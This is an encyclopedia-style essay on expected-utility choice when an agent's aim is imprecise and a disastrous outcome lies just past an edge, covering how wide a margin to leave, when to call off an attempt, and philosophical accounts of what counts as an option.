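# Expected-utility choice when small changes in aim produce very different outcomes

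## The problem: good and disastrous outcomes that lie close together

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and values. One problem arises when a very good outcome lies close to a very bad one and the agent cannot fully control which it gets. For example, in a satellite project, the best outcome is a satellite in working orbit, the worst is a botched launch, and scrapping the project beforehand falls somewhere in between. The best and worst outcomes come from almost the same actions, with the same rocket, crew and countdown, and may differ only by one faulty valve, while the intermediate outcome comes from an entirely different course of action.

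The example comes from a reader's comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 post "Aiming at the Target", made in a thread that members of the forum LessWrong later opened to discuss the post again. The commenter observed that a team can aim only slightly away from a botched launch before the sensible choice is to scrap the project. Adding tests or waiting for better weather lowers the chance of failure somewhat, but there is no half-successful launch worth half as much. The commenter concluded that an agent chooses a region of outcomes rather than a single outcome, and that the actual outcome then comes from somewhere inside that region.

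Yudkowsky wrote the post for another purpose, to describe what an observer knows about a competent agent whose individual moves the observer cannot predict. The preceding post, Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but still confidently predicts the arrival. "Aiming at the Target" generalises this. A powerful agent will steer the future into regions that rank higher in its preference ordering, its ranking of outcomes from worst to best. Yudkowsky pictures all possible outcomes inside a huge circle, with better ones nearer the centre and equally good ones on the same ring. An agent with better aim hits closer to the centre.

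In that picture, an outcome's distance from the centre is its rank, so a near miss is by definition nearly as good as a hit. But outcomes can also be close in a second sense, when a small slip would turn one into the other. The botched launch ranks on the outermost ring, well outside the scrapped project, yet only a small slip separates it from the bullseye. The satellite problem comes from this mismatch. The airport drive has little of it, since a wrong turn usually adds only a few minutes.

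Yudkowsky wrote in both "Aiming at the Target" and the earlier *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that a ranking of outcomes is not enough when results are uncertain. The observer also needs probabilities and a number for how good each outcome is, and can use these to compare whole plans. *Optimization* first measures an agent's power by the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieved, with a smaller share meaning more power. On that measure, a satellite team whose rocket fails in the last second ranks below a team that never built a rocket. Comparing their plans may well reverse the order, because launching may have been the better plan.

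### Aim, error and edge

The *aim* is the point or plan that the agent selects, and the *outcome* is what results. The *execution error* is the random difference between them. Its standard deviation, σ, measures how widely these errors scatter, so a practised driver backing up to a wall has a smaller σ than a learner. The *edge* is the boundary at which a small change in outcome turns a good result into a disastrous one. The *margin* is the distance that the agent leaves between its aim and the edge. *Calling off* means choosing a safe option of middling value instead of making the attempt.

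To compare aims, the agent needs a single figure for each. *Expected utility* is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the aim:

EU(aim) = p₁ · u₁ + p₂ · u₂ + p₃ · u₃ + …

Here u₁ is the utility of the first possible outcome, p₁ is its probability, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the orthodox view is that a rational agent prefers the option with the greatest such sum.

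The standard example is an invented, simplified version of the satellite problem. The outcome is a number, y, which is worth y to the agent if it is at most 10 and −100 if it is greater. Calling off the action is worth 3. The best possible outcome is therefore 10, but an outcome of 10.01 is as bad as any.

Suppose the agent hits its aim half the time, falls one unit short a quarter of the time, and goes one unit too far a quarter of the time. If it aims at 10, its expected utility is ¼ · 9 + ½ · 10 + ¼ · (−100) = −17.75. Three aims and the safe option compare as follows.

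| Choice | Margin | Chance of disaster | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim at 10 | 0 | 25% | −17.75 |
| Aim at 9.5 | 0.5 | 25% | −18.125 |
| Aim at 9 | 1 | 0% | 9 |
| Call off | none | 0% | 3 |

Backing away by half a unit makes matters slightly worse, because an error of one unit still carries the agent over the edge and the outcomes short of the edge are now worth less. Backing away by a whole unit removes the danger.

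Limiting errors to three sizes is artificial. If they follow a bell curve instead, every bit of retreat lowers the chance of disaster a little, and the sudden improvement between 9.5 and 9 disappears. But a slight retreat is still not enough. With σ = 1, an agent that aims at 9 has about a 16 percent chance of passing the edge and an expected utility of about −8.5, so it would do much better to call off the action.

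The figures 10, 3 and −100 are arbitrary in one respect, since doubling them all and adding 5 would not change any choice. Their relative spacing represents how the agent trades one chance against another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with holidays. In its example, someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is therefore three quarters of the way up that person's scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. In the standard example, calling off is 103/110 of the way up from disaster to the perfect result, so the agent is indifferent between calling off and a gamble with a 93.6 percent chance of 10 and a 6.4 percent chance of disaster. For a reader who would accept at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster in such a gamble,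 the figure for disaster would be about −7,000 instead of −100.

### Ordinary risk aversion

The agent in the standard example leaves a margin even though it is not risk-averse in the ordinary sense. A risk-averse person prefers a sure $50 to a coin flip for $100 or nothing, and the usual explanation within expected utility theory is that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. In the standard example, each unit of y up to the edge adds exactly one unit of utility, so the agent is indifferent between a sure 5 and a coin flip between 2 and 8.

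Beyond the edge, the agent can prefer a gamble to a sure outcome with the same average. A sure outcome of 11 has a utility of −100, while a coin flip between 9 and 13 has an expected utility of (9 − 100)/2 = −45.5. The agent therefore has no general aversion to risk. It aims below 10 because utility drops there and it cannot control the outcome exactly.

Risk aversion can also take a more radical form, in which the agent cares about the spread of outcomes in a way that no assignment of utilities can capture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists this as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory, along with infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods and imprecise probabilities. Such an agent may well keep a different margin. But an agent that simply maximises expected utility also has to choose a margin, so the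 need to choose one does not depend on accepting the challenge.

### Small changes in probability and small changes in outcome

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms, the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility. One of these axioms is called *continuity*, but a utility that drops suddenly from 10 to −100 does not violate it.

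The axiom concerns three prospects: a worst one A, a middling one B and a best one C. It requires that, for some probability p, the agent be indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. So no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance. Some people find this unreasonable, and many say they would not accept any chance of losing their lives in return for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would presumably cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

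The standard example satisfies the continuity axiom. With disaster as A, calling off as B and an outcome of 10 as C, the required p is 7/110, or about 6.4 percent, as before. The axiom concerns changes in the probabilities of fixed outcomes, so it does not limit how sharply utility can change between neighbouring outcomes.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't require a topology on the set of outcomes, meaning a notion of which outcomes lie close to which, so it doesn't guarantee that close outcomes have close utilities. In *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions*, Hosoya (2023) proves that a utility function continuous in outcomes, which does guarantee this, exists exactly when the preferences satisfy sequential continuity and the independence axiom (mixing the same third lottery into two lotteries, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them).

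That further condition mainly requires, roughly, that if every prospect in a series is no better than some alternative, and the series approaches a limit, then the limit is no better than the alternative either. The standard example breaks this rule. Sure outcomes of 10.1, 10.01, 10.001 and so on are all worse than calling off, but they approach 10, which is better than calling off. So an agent whose values change abruptly at some point can still be a coherent maximiser of expected utility. It lacks only a property that is natural to want when the outcomes are, say, sums of money.

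The agent has a margin to choose because the disaster is finitely bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility notes that the continuity axiom fails if some outcome has infinite disvalue. Any chance of such a disaster, however small, would then outweigh everything the agent could gain. With bell-curve errors, every aim carries some chance of disaster, so the agent would call off every attempt.

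Execution error links changes in outcome to changes in probability. A small shift in outcome can lower utility by 110, but when errors scatter smoothly, a small shift in aim only slightly changes the probability of disaster, and therefore expected utility. Expected utility can still change steeply as the aim shifts, but it doesn't jump.

### Long-run effects that nobody can map

Philosophers have written much about a different way in which tiny differences lead to enormous ones. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) considers someone who helps an old lady across the road. The delay changes by a few seconds when other people get home. Some of them conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child it is. Everything that child goes on to do is then partly a consequence of the help. In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) quotes the philosopher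 James Lenman's observation that some causal systems are "extremely sensitive to very small and localized variations" in their starting conditions. On this view, every act, however trivial, differs only slightly from one that would lead to catastrophe.

Greaves argues that in simple cases these effects should make no difference to the choice. The agent can imagine that helping leads to a good distant future and walking on leads to a bad one, but has no more reason to believe this than the reverse. If the agent gives both possibilities equal probability, they add nothing to the difference in expected value between the two acts. (This relies on a principle of indifference, which Lenman rejects.) A satellite team, by contrast, has good reason to think that skipping a test makes a botched launch more likely, even though it cannot tell whether this launch will fail. Greaves classes an effect as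 foreseeable if its probability clearly depends on the choice, so a disaster just past a known edge is foreseeable.

*Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek 2024) comes closer to the satellite problem. Suppose that entering a pub 17 milliseconds after a certain second would begin a history full of saints and geniuses, and that entering at 18 milliseconds would begin one full of tyrants. Nobody could know this, which is the problem of cluelessness. Hájek then supposes that God reveals it, but the knowledge is useless because nobody can time their steps so finely. Hájek calls this inability *clumsiness* and uses it as an objection to objective consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences.

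Clumsiness is execution error so large, relative to the good and bad regions, that aiming achieves nothing. Suppose the single edge of the standard example is replaced with narrow strips, each a thousandth of a unit wide and worth 10 and −100 by turns, and the agent has bell-curve errors with σ = 1. Wherever it aims, even with a perfect map of the strips, it has an even chance of landing in a good strip or a bad one, so its expected utility is about −45 everywhere. With a single edge at 10 and the same errors, moving the aim from 10 to 8 cuts the chance of disaster from 50 percent to about 2 percent. Choosing an aim is worthwhile when the good region is wide compared with the error and the agent has some idea where the region ends.

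Greaves also describes complex cases, in which the agent has reasons to expect large unforeseen effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Friederich gives the example of a politician deciding whether to go to war with a neighbouring country. Such an agent has serious arguments for placing the disaster on either side of its choice, and may be unable to settle on any probabilities. By contrast, an agent that is unsure only whether the edge lies at 9 or at 11 can assign a probability to each position and still calculate expected utilities.

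## What the agent chooses when success is not guaranteed

Suppose a satellite team that wants to reach orbit lists "reach orbit" and "call off" as its options and calculates the expected utility of each in the usual way. A botched launch has probability zero given that the satellite reaches orbit, so in the standard example "reach orbit" is worth 10, the value of a perfect result. This is higher than the value of calling off, which is 3.

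This calculation does not include the team's skill. The result is 10 both for an agent that often misses by five units and for one that never misses. With the three sizes of error used earlier, actually aiming at 10 has an expected utility of −17.75, so a team that trusts the calculation and tries to reach orbit ends up far worse off, on average, than one that calls it off.

The mistake is to list reaching orbit as an option. An *option* is something the agent can choose, and it is what a decision rule applies to. The team can only hope to reach orbit. It is surprisingly hard to say in general what counts as an option. In roulette, the rules of the game settle this, as Hedden (2012) observes in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, but most choices have no such rules.

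### Lewis's definition

The usual starting point is the philosopher David Lewis's 1981 definition of an agent's options as the most detailed descriptions of the present action that the agent can make true at will. These descriptions divide up the possibilities, so exactly one of them is true.

This seems to exclude reaching orbit, since nobody reaches orbit at will, but it still lets in facts the team doesn't control. Suppose the wind at high altitude will in fact be calm, and the team can neither check nor change this. By launching, the team makes it true that it launches in calm wind. That description is more detailed than "launch", so "launch" is removed from the list of options, and every remaining option includes calm wind. The calculation then leaves out the chance of a storm, just as it left out the chance of a botched launch when "reach orbit" was an option. Schwarz makes the same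 objection in *What are our options?* with a simpler case, in which someone who raises a hand also makes it true that they raise a hand and that Caesar crossed the Rubicon.

Schwarz's repair excludes any option that entails a fact the agent cannot control and is not certain of. This rules out "launch in calm wind" but keeps "launch". Lewis had considered only the agent's powers, while Schwarz also considers its information.

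Even that may not be enough, because an agent may be able to bring something about without knowing which of its possible actions would do so. For example, the proposition "launch if and only if the wind will be calm" entails nothing about the wind, and if the wind is going to be calm, the team makes it true by launching. If this option is valued by its outcomes, none of them will include a launch in a storm. Schwarz, in *What are our options? (again)*, raises this kind of difficulty against a similar repair, using the example of a person who presses a button if and only if it is a light switch.

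### Pollock on action omnipotence

*Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (Pollock, 2002) starts from ordinary actions, such as going to a film or taking red wine to a dinner party. Suppose someone would enjoy a film more than an evening with a book, can get to the cinema only by bus, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a bus strike. The possible strike matters to the choice, but it doesn't change the expected value of going to the film, because that value averages over what happens if the person does go.

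Choosing the ordinary action with the highest expected value is therefore reasonable only if the agent can perform every action without fail. Pollock calls this assumption *action omnipotence*. Decision analysts usually avoid the problem by replacing "go to the film" with "try to go to the film", which moves the uncertainty from the action to its consequences. Pollock asks whether any kind of action meets the two conditions this would require, which are that the agent is certain to succeed if it tries and certain to be able to try.

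Simple bodily movements are the wrong options to evaluate when the agent might be unable to perform them. Suppose a person must choose now between $10 for wiggling the left index finger in ten minutes and $100 for wiggling the right one, which is currently paralysed and may not recover in time. If the options are the movements themselves, wiggling the right finger has the higher expected utility, however slim the chance of recovery.

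Pollock thinks evaluating decisions works no better. A decision to run for Congress might anger a spouse who would later come to enjoy the campaign, and people often decide to go to the grocery store but never go. Both facts affect the expected value of deciding, but Pollock thinks neither bears on whether to run or to go shopping. The first example is weaker than it looks, because someone who decides to run will probably run, so the expected value of deciding already includes the spouse's later enjoyment.

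The finger case is easy to handle if the agent chooses whether to try, since trying to move the right finger is the better choice whenever the chance of success is above 10 percent. But Pollock argues that an agent cannot always try. Someone who has watched a wooden block burn to nothing cannot even try to paint it red. The person's belief prevents the attempt, since someone who wrongly thought the block had survived could still try, for instance by switching on paint sprayers aimed at where it used to be. There is also always some delay between a decision and the act, so an agent can never be certain when deciding that it will be able to try. Pollock concludes that no action is infallibly performable. If he is right, a rule restricted to infallibly performable actions would not apply to any action.

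Pollock therefore keeps ordinary actions and changes how to score them:

score(A) = P(can try A) · [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing, given that the agent can try A)]

EV stands for expected value. The subtraction matters because some of the value may be there whatever the agent does. Suppose an agent gets $10 regardless. Action A would add another $10, but the agent has only a 50 percent chance of being able to try it, while B would certainly add $1. Discounting the totals gives ½ · 20 = 10 for A and 11 for B, which wrongly ranks B above A. Discounting only the additions gives 5 for A and 1 for B.

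Pollock proves that ranking actions by this score is equivalent to ranking *conditional policies* by their ordinary expected value. Each policy has the form "try A if you can try A, and otherwise do nothing". On this account, choosing to launch means adopting the policy of trying to launch if you can try, and otherwise doing nothing.

In *Trying without fail*, Holguín and Lederman (2024) defend trying against part of this attack. They argue that anyone who tries to try to do something thereby tries to do it, and that people can try to do what they believe impossible. Someone asked to lift a rock with their mind will stare at it and scrunch up their face, but if asked to lift it while staying still, they may not know how to begin. Perhaps the person with the burnt block likewise lacks only an idea of how to try.

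If so, trying meets the first of Pollock's conditions, but it may not meet the second. Pollock gives the example of a war game in which the enemy may destroy an aeroplane before the player can use it, and choosing to try does not remove that risk. Similarly, a team that plans to launch a rocket tomorrow may have no rocket by then, so it can be more confident of what it can begin doing now.

### Hedden on decisions

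Hedden treats decisions as the agent's options. The argument concerns what people ought to do given their own beliefs. In this sense, someone who justifiably believes that some pills are painkillers ought to give them to a friend with a headache, even if the pills are really rat poison. Hedden sets three requirements for an option: the agent must be able to do it, the agent must believe that they can do it, and any two agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options.

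The second requirement comes from the case of Jane, a hiker who reaches a fast-flowing creek. She can ford it, and doing so would be her best option, but the water is up to mid-thigh and she seriously doubts that she would make it. Hedden denies that she ought to ford the creek. The expected-utility calculation for fording goes wrong because fording the creek includes getting across, so the outcomes in which she tries and fails have probability zero.

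For the third requirement, Hedden adds a Twin Jane, who has the same beliefs and desires as Jane but cannot cross. If options depended on actual abilities, Jane ought to cross and her twin ought to turn back, even though neither could tell which one she was.

Hedden argues that decisions satisfy all three requirements, as long as the decisions open to an agent depend only on its state of mind. The philosopher Michael Bratman, for example, holds that an agent can decide to do anything unless it believes that the decision would be ineffective. On this view, Jane can decide to ford the creek, and the expected utility of that decision accounts for the chance that the current sweeps her away.

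Hedden presents Jane's case as a counterexample to Lewis, among others. Schwarz replies that fording the creek is not an option on Lewis's definition. If it were, all of Jane's options would have to include the fact that she is strong enough to ford it, so they would leave out the possibility that she is not. According to Schwarz, the real problem with the definition is that in many situations nothing qualifies as an option.

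### Koon's objection

In *Options Must Be External*, Koon (2020) argues that Hedden's first and third requirements cannot both hold. Any agent could have a duplicate with exactly the same state of mind whom an unseen bus is about to kill. Making a decision takes at least a moment, and the duplicate will die before it can make one, so it has no options under the first requirement. The third requirement then implies that the original agent has none either. Since the same reasoning applies to every agent, the two requirements together imply that nobody ever has any options.

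Hedden considers cases in which a hidden demon would block a decision before the agent could make it, and suggests that the demands of rationality do not apply to such agents. Koon finds this implausible. Suppose a guardian angel would stop someone from deciding to jump into a woodchipper but would not otherwise interfere. That person would still be foolish to buy lottery tickets instead of investing the money.

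Koon keeps the ability requirement but gives up the idea that options depend on the mind alone. Options can still be mental acts, but they are "external" in that they also depend on the world. Koon suggests that an option is a complete combination of the smallest movements under the agent's conscious control, covering what each muscle and mental faculty does over the next brief interval. For a launch director, one option would be pressing the key in a particular way, together with everything else the director's body and mind are doing.

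The argument from the doomed duplicate seems right about what the agent can do, but a choice under uncertainty also depends on what the agent knows it can do. Koon mentions in a footnote that Hedden later gave up the belief requirement because of a related problem. Someone who believes, without being certain, that they can walk a tightrope across a canyon would satisfy the requirement, but it would still be reckless to value the walk as if success were guaranteed.

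### Schwarz's virtual options

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, considers a stricter test, on which something is an option only if the agent could become rationally certain of it merely by making a decision. Suppose someone has a blueberry and a poisonous tutsan berry and cannot tell them apart. They may be certain that some available choice amounts to eating the blueberry, but no decision could make them certain that they are eating it, so "eat the blueberry" fails the test. "Reach orbit" also fails, even for a team that knows that one of its possible launch settings would work.

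But almost nothing else passes the test either. Schwarz uses Richard Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman, who adjusts posture and rifle to the wind and so chooses among thousands of slightly different positions. The description "shoot at the target" does not distinguish between them. One that gave the rifle's exact angles would, but the marksman would not know whether it was true. Considering decisions instead of outward acts doesn't help much, since people can be unsure exactly what they have decided, or whether they have the willpower to decide it.

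Jeffrey's own solution was to treat an option as a set of probabilities for different acts. Schwarz illustrates this with a robot that wants to move left but assigns probability 0.2 to being stopped by something such as a glass wall. Its option is to move left with probability 0.8 and stay put with probability 0.2. If it learns that the floor may be slippery, both probabilities might become 0.5. Jeffrey's account does not explain where these probabilities come from.

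Schwarz's answer is to give the agent a "virtual" proposition, such as X*, for each internal state that can control its behaviour. X* describes nothing in the world, not even "I move left" or "I decide to move left", so the agent can be certain of it without ruling out any way the world might be. The agent assigns probabilities to what happens given X*, and revises them as it sees what follows when it chooses X*.

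This solves the marksman's problem, but it leaves the agent with options that nobody can put into words. Like Hedden, Schwarz also sets aside cases in which something prevents the agent from making the choice. In practice, people can usually still describe their options in the ordinary way. Schwarz's *The Mystery of Agency* gives the example of choosing between pizza and pasta. The restaurant might have run out, or the waiter might refuse to serve the table, but these possibilities count about equally against both options and can be ignored.

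For the agent to ignore possible failures, they must also be about equally likely whichever option it chooses. If each order fails with probability q, and failure is worth c, the agent compares (1 − q) · pizza + q · c with (1 − q) · pasta + q · c, and the better option is the same as in a direct comparison of pizza and pasta. A satellite team can ignore failures of this kind too, but it cannot ignore a botched launch, because only launching risks one.

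### Different verdicts on the satellite

Often the dispute changes only how the option is described. If the team can start the countdown now, is sure that it can, and will carry on as planned, its choice to aim at 9 has an expected utility of 9 with the three sizes of error used earlier. This is true whether the option is to try to launch, to decide to launch, to press the key or to choose some X*.

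The accounts can disagree when something may go wrong between the choice and the attempt. In each of the three variations below, calling off is worth 3 and doing nothing at all is worth 0.

In the first case, a fully tested launch is worth 9, but the team expects that once it commits to launching, it will never run the tests, and an untested launch is worth −17.75. In the second case, there is a 50 percent chance that the launch site will be unavailable, and the team owes a fee worth 2 as soon as it decides to launch, even if it can't use the site. In the third case, someone must hold down a safety switch throughout the launch, and there is a 10 percent chance that their hand will cramp and cause a disaster.

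| What the team evaluates | Tests it will not do | Fee and unavailable site | Hand that may cramp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy of trying if able | 9 | 3.5 | −1.9 |
| Decision | −17.75 | 2.5 | −1.9 |
| Combination of movements | −17.75 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Virtual option | −17.75 | 2.5 | −1.9 |

Pollock would apparently recommend launching in the first two cases, while the other three accounts favour calling off the launch. The team could do the tests if it tried, so its expected laziness doesn't lower Pollock's score for the plan. The fee lowers the value of an attempt from 9 to 7, and Pollock's score is ½ · 7 = 3.5 because it counts the team as having done nothing whenever an attempt is impossible. In reality, the team would pay the fee even then.

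The other figures seem a better guide to action, because they show what the team can expect to get by choosing as it does. Hedden discusses a similar case, in which a professor is invited to write an article but expects never to write it if they accept. Hedden advises the professor to decline. The professor may still deserve criticism for being weak-willed, but not for taking the weakness into account.

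In the third case, Koon's account differs from the others. If the hand will in fact obey, holding down the switch is one of the movements the team can make, and its value given that someone makes it is 9. Unless a further restriction rules it out, Koon's account repeats the error in the bus-strike example. The other accounts include the possibility of a cramp, so they value holding down the switch at 0.9 · 9 + 0.1 · (−100) = −1.9.

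### Aims as options

Calculating where to aim requires a list of aims that the agent is sure, at least for practical purposes, it can adopt. It also requires a probability distribution for each aim over everything that might follow, including failures. It doesn't require a final theory of options. When errors vary continuously, expected utility is calculated with an integral instead of a sum.

This list includes "aim at 9" but not "land at 9", because the agent cannot be sure of landing there. If the agent might not carry out its aim, as with the hand that may cramp, the probabilities include that possibility. The list also includes calling off, which has a single certain outcome.

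Treating every number as a possible aim is a simplification. As Koon points out, if people cannot choose to move a hand six micrometres rather than seven, these are not separate options for them. The simplification should make little difference for an agent whose errors are much larger than its smallest possible adjustment.

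## How far from the edge expected utility tells the agent to aim

When an agent's errors follow a bell curve, each aim comes with its own curve of possible outcomes, centred on the aim and with standard deviation σ. Moving the aim slides the curve along the line of outcomes, while the utilities stay where they are. The expected utility of an aim a is

EU(a) = ∫ u(y) · f(y − a) dy

Here u(y) is the utility of outcome y and f is the density of the errors, so f(y − a) measures how likely the agent is to land near y when it aims at a.

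### Why expected utility has no sudden drop

The aim appears only inside f in the formula, so if f is smooth, expected utility changes smoothly as the aim shifts, even if u drops suddenly. In the standard example with σ = 1, moving the aim from 10 to 10.01 puts another 0.4 percent of the bell curve past the edge, and expected utility falls by 0.43.

*Divergence of choices despite similarity of characteristics* (Bonanno and Zeeman, 1988) points out the same effect in a forecasting problem. Agents forecast a quantity such as a stock price, win a prize if they are nearly right and pay a fine if they are badly wrong. The loss jumps at two sizes of error, but the expected loss is a smooth function of the forecast.

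The curve is steeper when σ is smaller. If σ is 0.01 instead of 1, moving the aim from 10 to 10.01 raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 84 percent and lowers expected utility by about 37.5 units. The smoothing also requires errors that vary continuously, unlike the three fixed sizes used earlier.

### The best margin

The margin is kσ, where k is the number of standard deviations between the aim and the edge. The standard bell curve has height φ(k) at k, and a proportion Φ(k) of its area lies below k. The agent stays on the safe side of the edge with probability Φ(k).

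Suppose the agent moves its aim a tiny distance h closer to the edge. It gains h whenever the outcome stays on the safe side, which is worth h · Φ(k) on average. But outcomes that would have fallen within h of the edge now cross it. These have probability h · φ(k)/σ, and each costs 110, the drop from 10 to −100. At the best aim the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

φ(k) / Φ(k) = σ / (10 + 100)

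The left side falls steadily as k rises, so only one value of k satisfies the equation. That value has no neat formula, but trial and error finds it quickly. With σ = 1, the right side is 0.00909. The left side is 0.0176 at k = 2.5, 0.0091 at k = 2.75 and 0.0044 at k = 3, so the best aim is about 10 − 2.75 = 7.25.

The expected utility of any aim a is

EU(a) = a · Φ(k) − σ · φ(k) − 100 · [1 − Φ(k)]

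At the best aim this is roughly 7.23 − 0.01 − 0.30 = 6.92. With σ = 1, any aim between 3 and about 8.3 is better than calling it off.

| σ | Best aim | Margin | k | Chance of disaster | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9.65 | 0.35 | 3.49 | 0.02% | 9.62 |
| 0.5 | 8.50 | 1.50 | 2.99 | 0.14% | 8.35 |
| 1 | 7.25 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0.30% | 6.92 |
| 2 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 2.49 | 0.64% | 4.31 |
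| 2.54 | 3.93 | 6.07 | 2.39 | 0.84% | 3.00 |

A clumsier agent keeps a wider margin but still accepts a higher chance of disaster, because it has to give up more utility for the same safety. When σ is 2, the agent does best to aim at 5.02. To keep k at 2.75, it would have to aim at 4.5, which would lose about half a unit of utility on nearly every attempt and prevent a disaster in about one attempt in 300.

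Most of what the agent loses through inaccuracy comes from leaving a margin. With σ = 1, it falls short of a perfect 10 by 3.08, with 2.75 due to aiming low and about 0.33 due to the disasters that still happen. An observer who saw a long run of mediocre successes might well think the agent timid.

Aiming too high reduces expected utility more than aiming too low. With σ = 1, aiming one unit too high reduces it by about 3.1, compared with about 0.7 for aiming one unit too low. Expected utility is almost flat near the best aim, so an agent that misses it by a tenth of a unit loses only about 0.014.

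### The same formula in a factory

Manufacturers face this problem when they fill containers. A container that falls below the stated weight sells at a reduced price, and anything above that weight is product given away. Misiorek and Barnett (1995), in *Factors Affecting the Choice of Target for a Process*, build on a 1977 solution by Hunter and Kartha, in which the best margin satisfies

φ(k) / Φ(k) = eσ / (A − B)

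where e is the cost of each unit given away, A is the income from a full container and B the income from an underfilled one. The drop at the edge is A − B, which was 110 in the standard example, and e is the cost of each unit of retreat, which was 1.

In their figures for the Hunter–Kartha model, the required quantity is 1, and the best margin grows from 0.03 at σ = 0.01 to 0.18 at around σ = 0.2, then shrinks to 0.02 at σ = 0.47. When the filling machine is that erratic, many containers will fall short whatever the target, and a wide margin mostly gives product away. The margin in the standard example would also start to shrink, but only at a σ of about 39, and the agent would call off the attempt at a much smaller σ.

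Misiorek and Barnett conclude that if a process becomes more variable, adjusting the target achieves little and the firm should work on reducing the variability. Adjusting the target achieves little only if the drop is mild. In the standard example, if σ doubles from 1 to 2 and the agent keeps aiming at 7.25, its expected utility falls from 6.92 to −2.1. Moving the aim to 5.02 raises it to 4.31.

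The second half is better supported. At the best aim, a small rise in σ lowers expected utility by about k times the rise, so an agent with σ = 1 should accept a loss of up to about 0.27 in expected utility to avoid a rise to 1.1.

### When to call off

As σ grows, the value of the best attempt falls, reaching 3, the value of calling off, near σ = 2.54. The best aim at that σ is about 3.9. A less accurate agent should not make the attempt, so no agent in the standard example has reason to aim below 3.9. The agent gives up while its best aim is still above 3 because an attempt aimed at 3.9 carries about 0.9 units of expected loss from disasters.

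The value of calling off affects whether the agent makes the attempt but not where it aims, because it does not appear in the margin formula. If calling off were worth 0 instead of 3, the agent would make the attempt for σ up to about 3.8, with aims as low as 1.5, but an agent with σ = 1 would still aim at 7.25.

The agent's behaviour changes abruptly at 2.54 even though its expected utility does not. Just below that figure it aims at 3.9, just above it it stays at home, and at the crossover it has nothing to choose between the two. (Abrupt switches can also happen between two distant aims, in problems where expected utility has more than one peak.)

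### A worse disaster

Suppose now that the disaster is worth −1,000 instead of −100. The drop at the edge becomes 1,010, and with σ = 1 the condition is φ(k)/Φ(k) = 1/1,010, which widens the margin only from k = 2.75 to k = 3.46. The bell curve's tail thins out so fast that this extra 0.71 cuts the chance of disaster from 0.30 to 0.027 percent, a factor of eleven. Because the disaster is only ten times as bad, the agent's average loss to disasters falls slightly.

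For margins of this size, Φ(k) is almost 1, and the condition reduces to a useful approximation:

k ≈ √(2 · ln(0.4 · D/σ))

where D is the drop at the edge and ln is the natural logarithm. The margin depends on the square root of a logarithm of the drop, which grows extremely slowly. Even for a reader who puts the disaster at −7,000, the figure that matched a tolerance of one in a thousand, the best aim with σ = 1 is still about 6. Where a worse disaster does have a noticeable effect is on the decision to try. At −1,000 the agent should call off once σ passes about 1.97, instead of 2.54.

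Structural engineers set safety targets in a similar way. The model code of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) includes a chapter, *Target Reliability*, on how reliable a structure should be. It measures reliability with an index that corresponds to k. In the simplest case, the index is the number of standard deviations between the expected state of the structure and failure. The recommended values come largely from weighing the cost of more safety against the expected loss from failure.

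For structures with ordinary safety costs, the index rises from 3.7 where failure would have minor consequences to 4.4 where it would have large ones. This small increase cuts the yearly chance of failure from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200,000. The code also recommends a lower target where loads or strengths are very uncertain, as in earthquakes, because a high one would be too expensive. Where the consequences would be extreme, JCSS recommends a full cost–benefit analysis and warns that the structure perhaps should not be built. All three recommendations match the results for the standard example. But the table of targets excludes failures due to human error or ignorance, which may well be the ones the bell curve describes poorly.

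### Errors with fat tails

There is strong evidence, at least in science, that errors often do not follow a bell curve. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. He took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference by their stated uncertainty. If the errors followed a bell curve and the stated uncertainties were correct, fewer than one pair in a million would differ by more than five times that uncertainty, but 12 percent did in comparisons between laboratories.

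The differences fitted Student-t distributions with about two to three degrees of freedom. A Student-t curve looks like a bell curve in the middle, but its tails shrink only as a power of the distance from the center, and fewer degrees of freedom mean fatter tails. These are errors of measurement rather than aim, and some of the excess of large errors must come from scientists who understated their uncertainty. But Bailey attributes the large errors to mistakes and unforeseen problems, which surely affect launch teams too.

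Vasermanis, Nechval and Nechval (2002), in *Optimization of Target Value for an Industrial Process*, adapt the margin condition to other error distributions by replacing φ(k)/Φ(k) with the density of the errors at the edge divided by the probability of staying on the safe side. For a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the density at a distance x from the aim is 2/[π(1 + x²)²]. Setting the ratio to 1/110, and then to 1/1,010 for the worse disaster, gives the following.

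| Errors (σ = 1) | Value of disaster | Margin | Chance of disaster | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | −100 | 2.75 | 0.30% | 6.92 |
| Normal | −1,000 | 3.46 | 0.03% | 6.27 |
| Fat-tailed | −100 | 2.72 | 0.90% | 6.27 |
| Fat-tailed | −1,000 | 4.94 | 0.17% | 3.36 |

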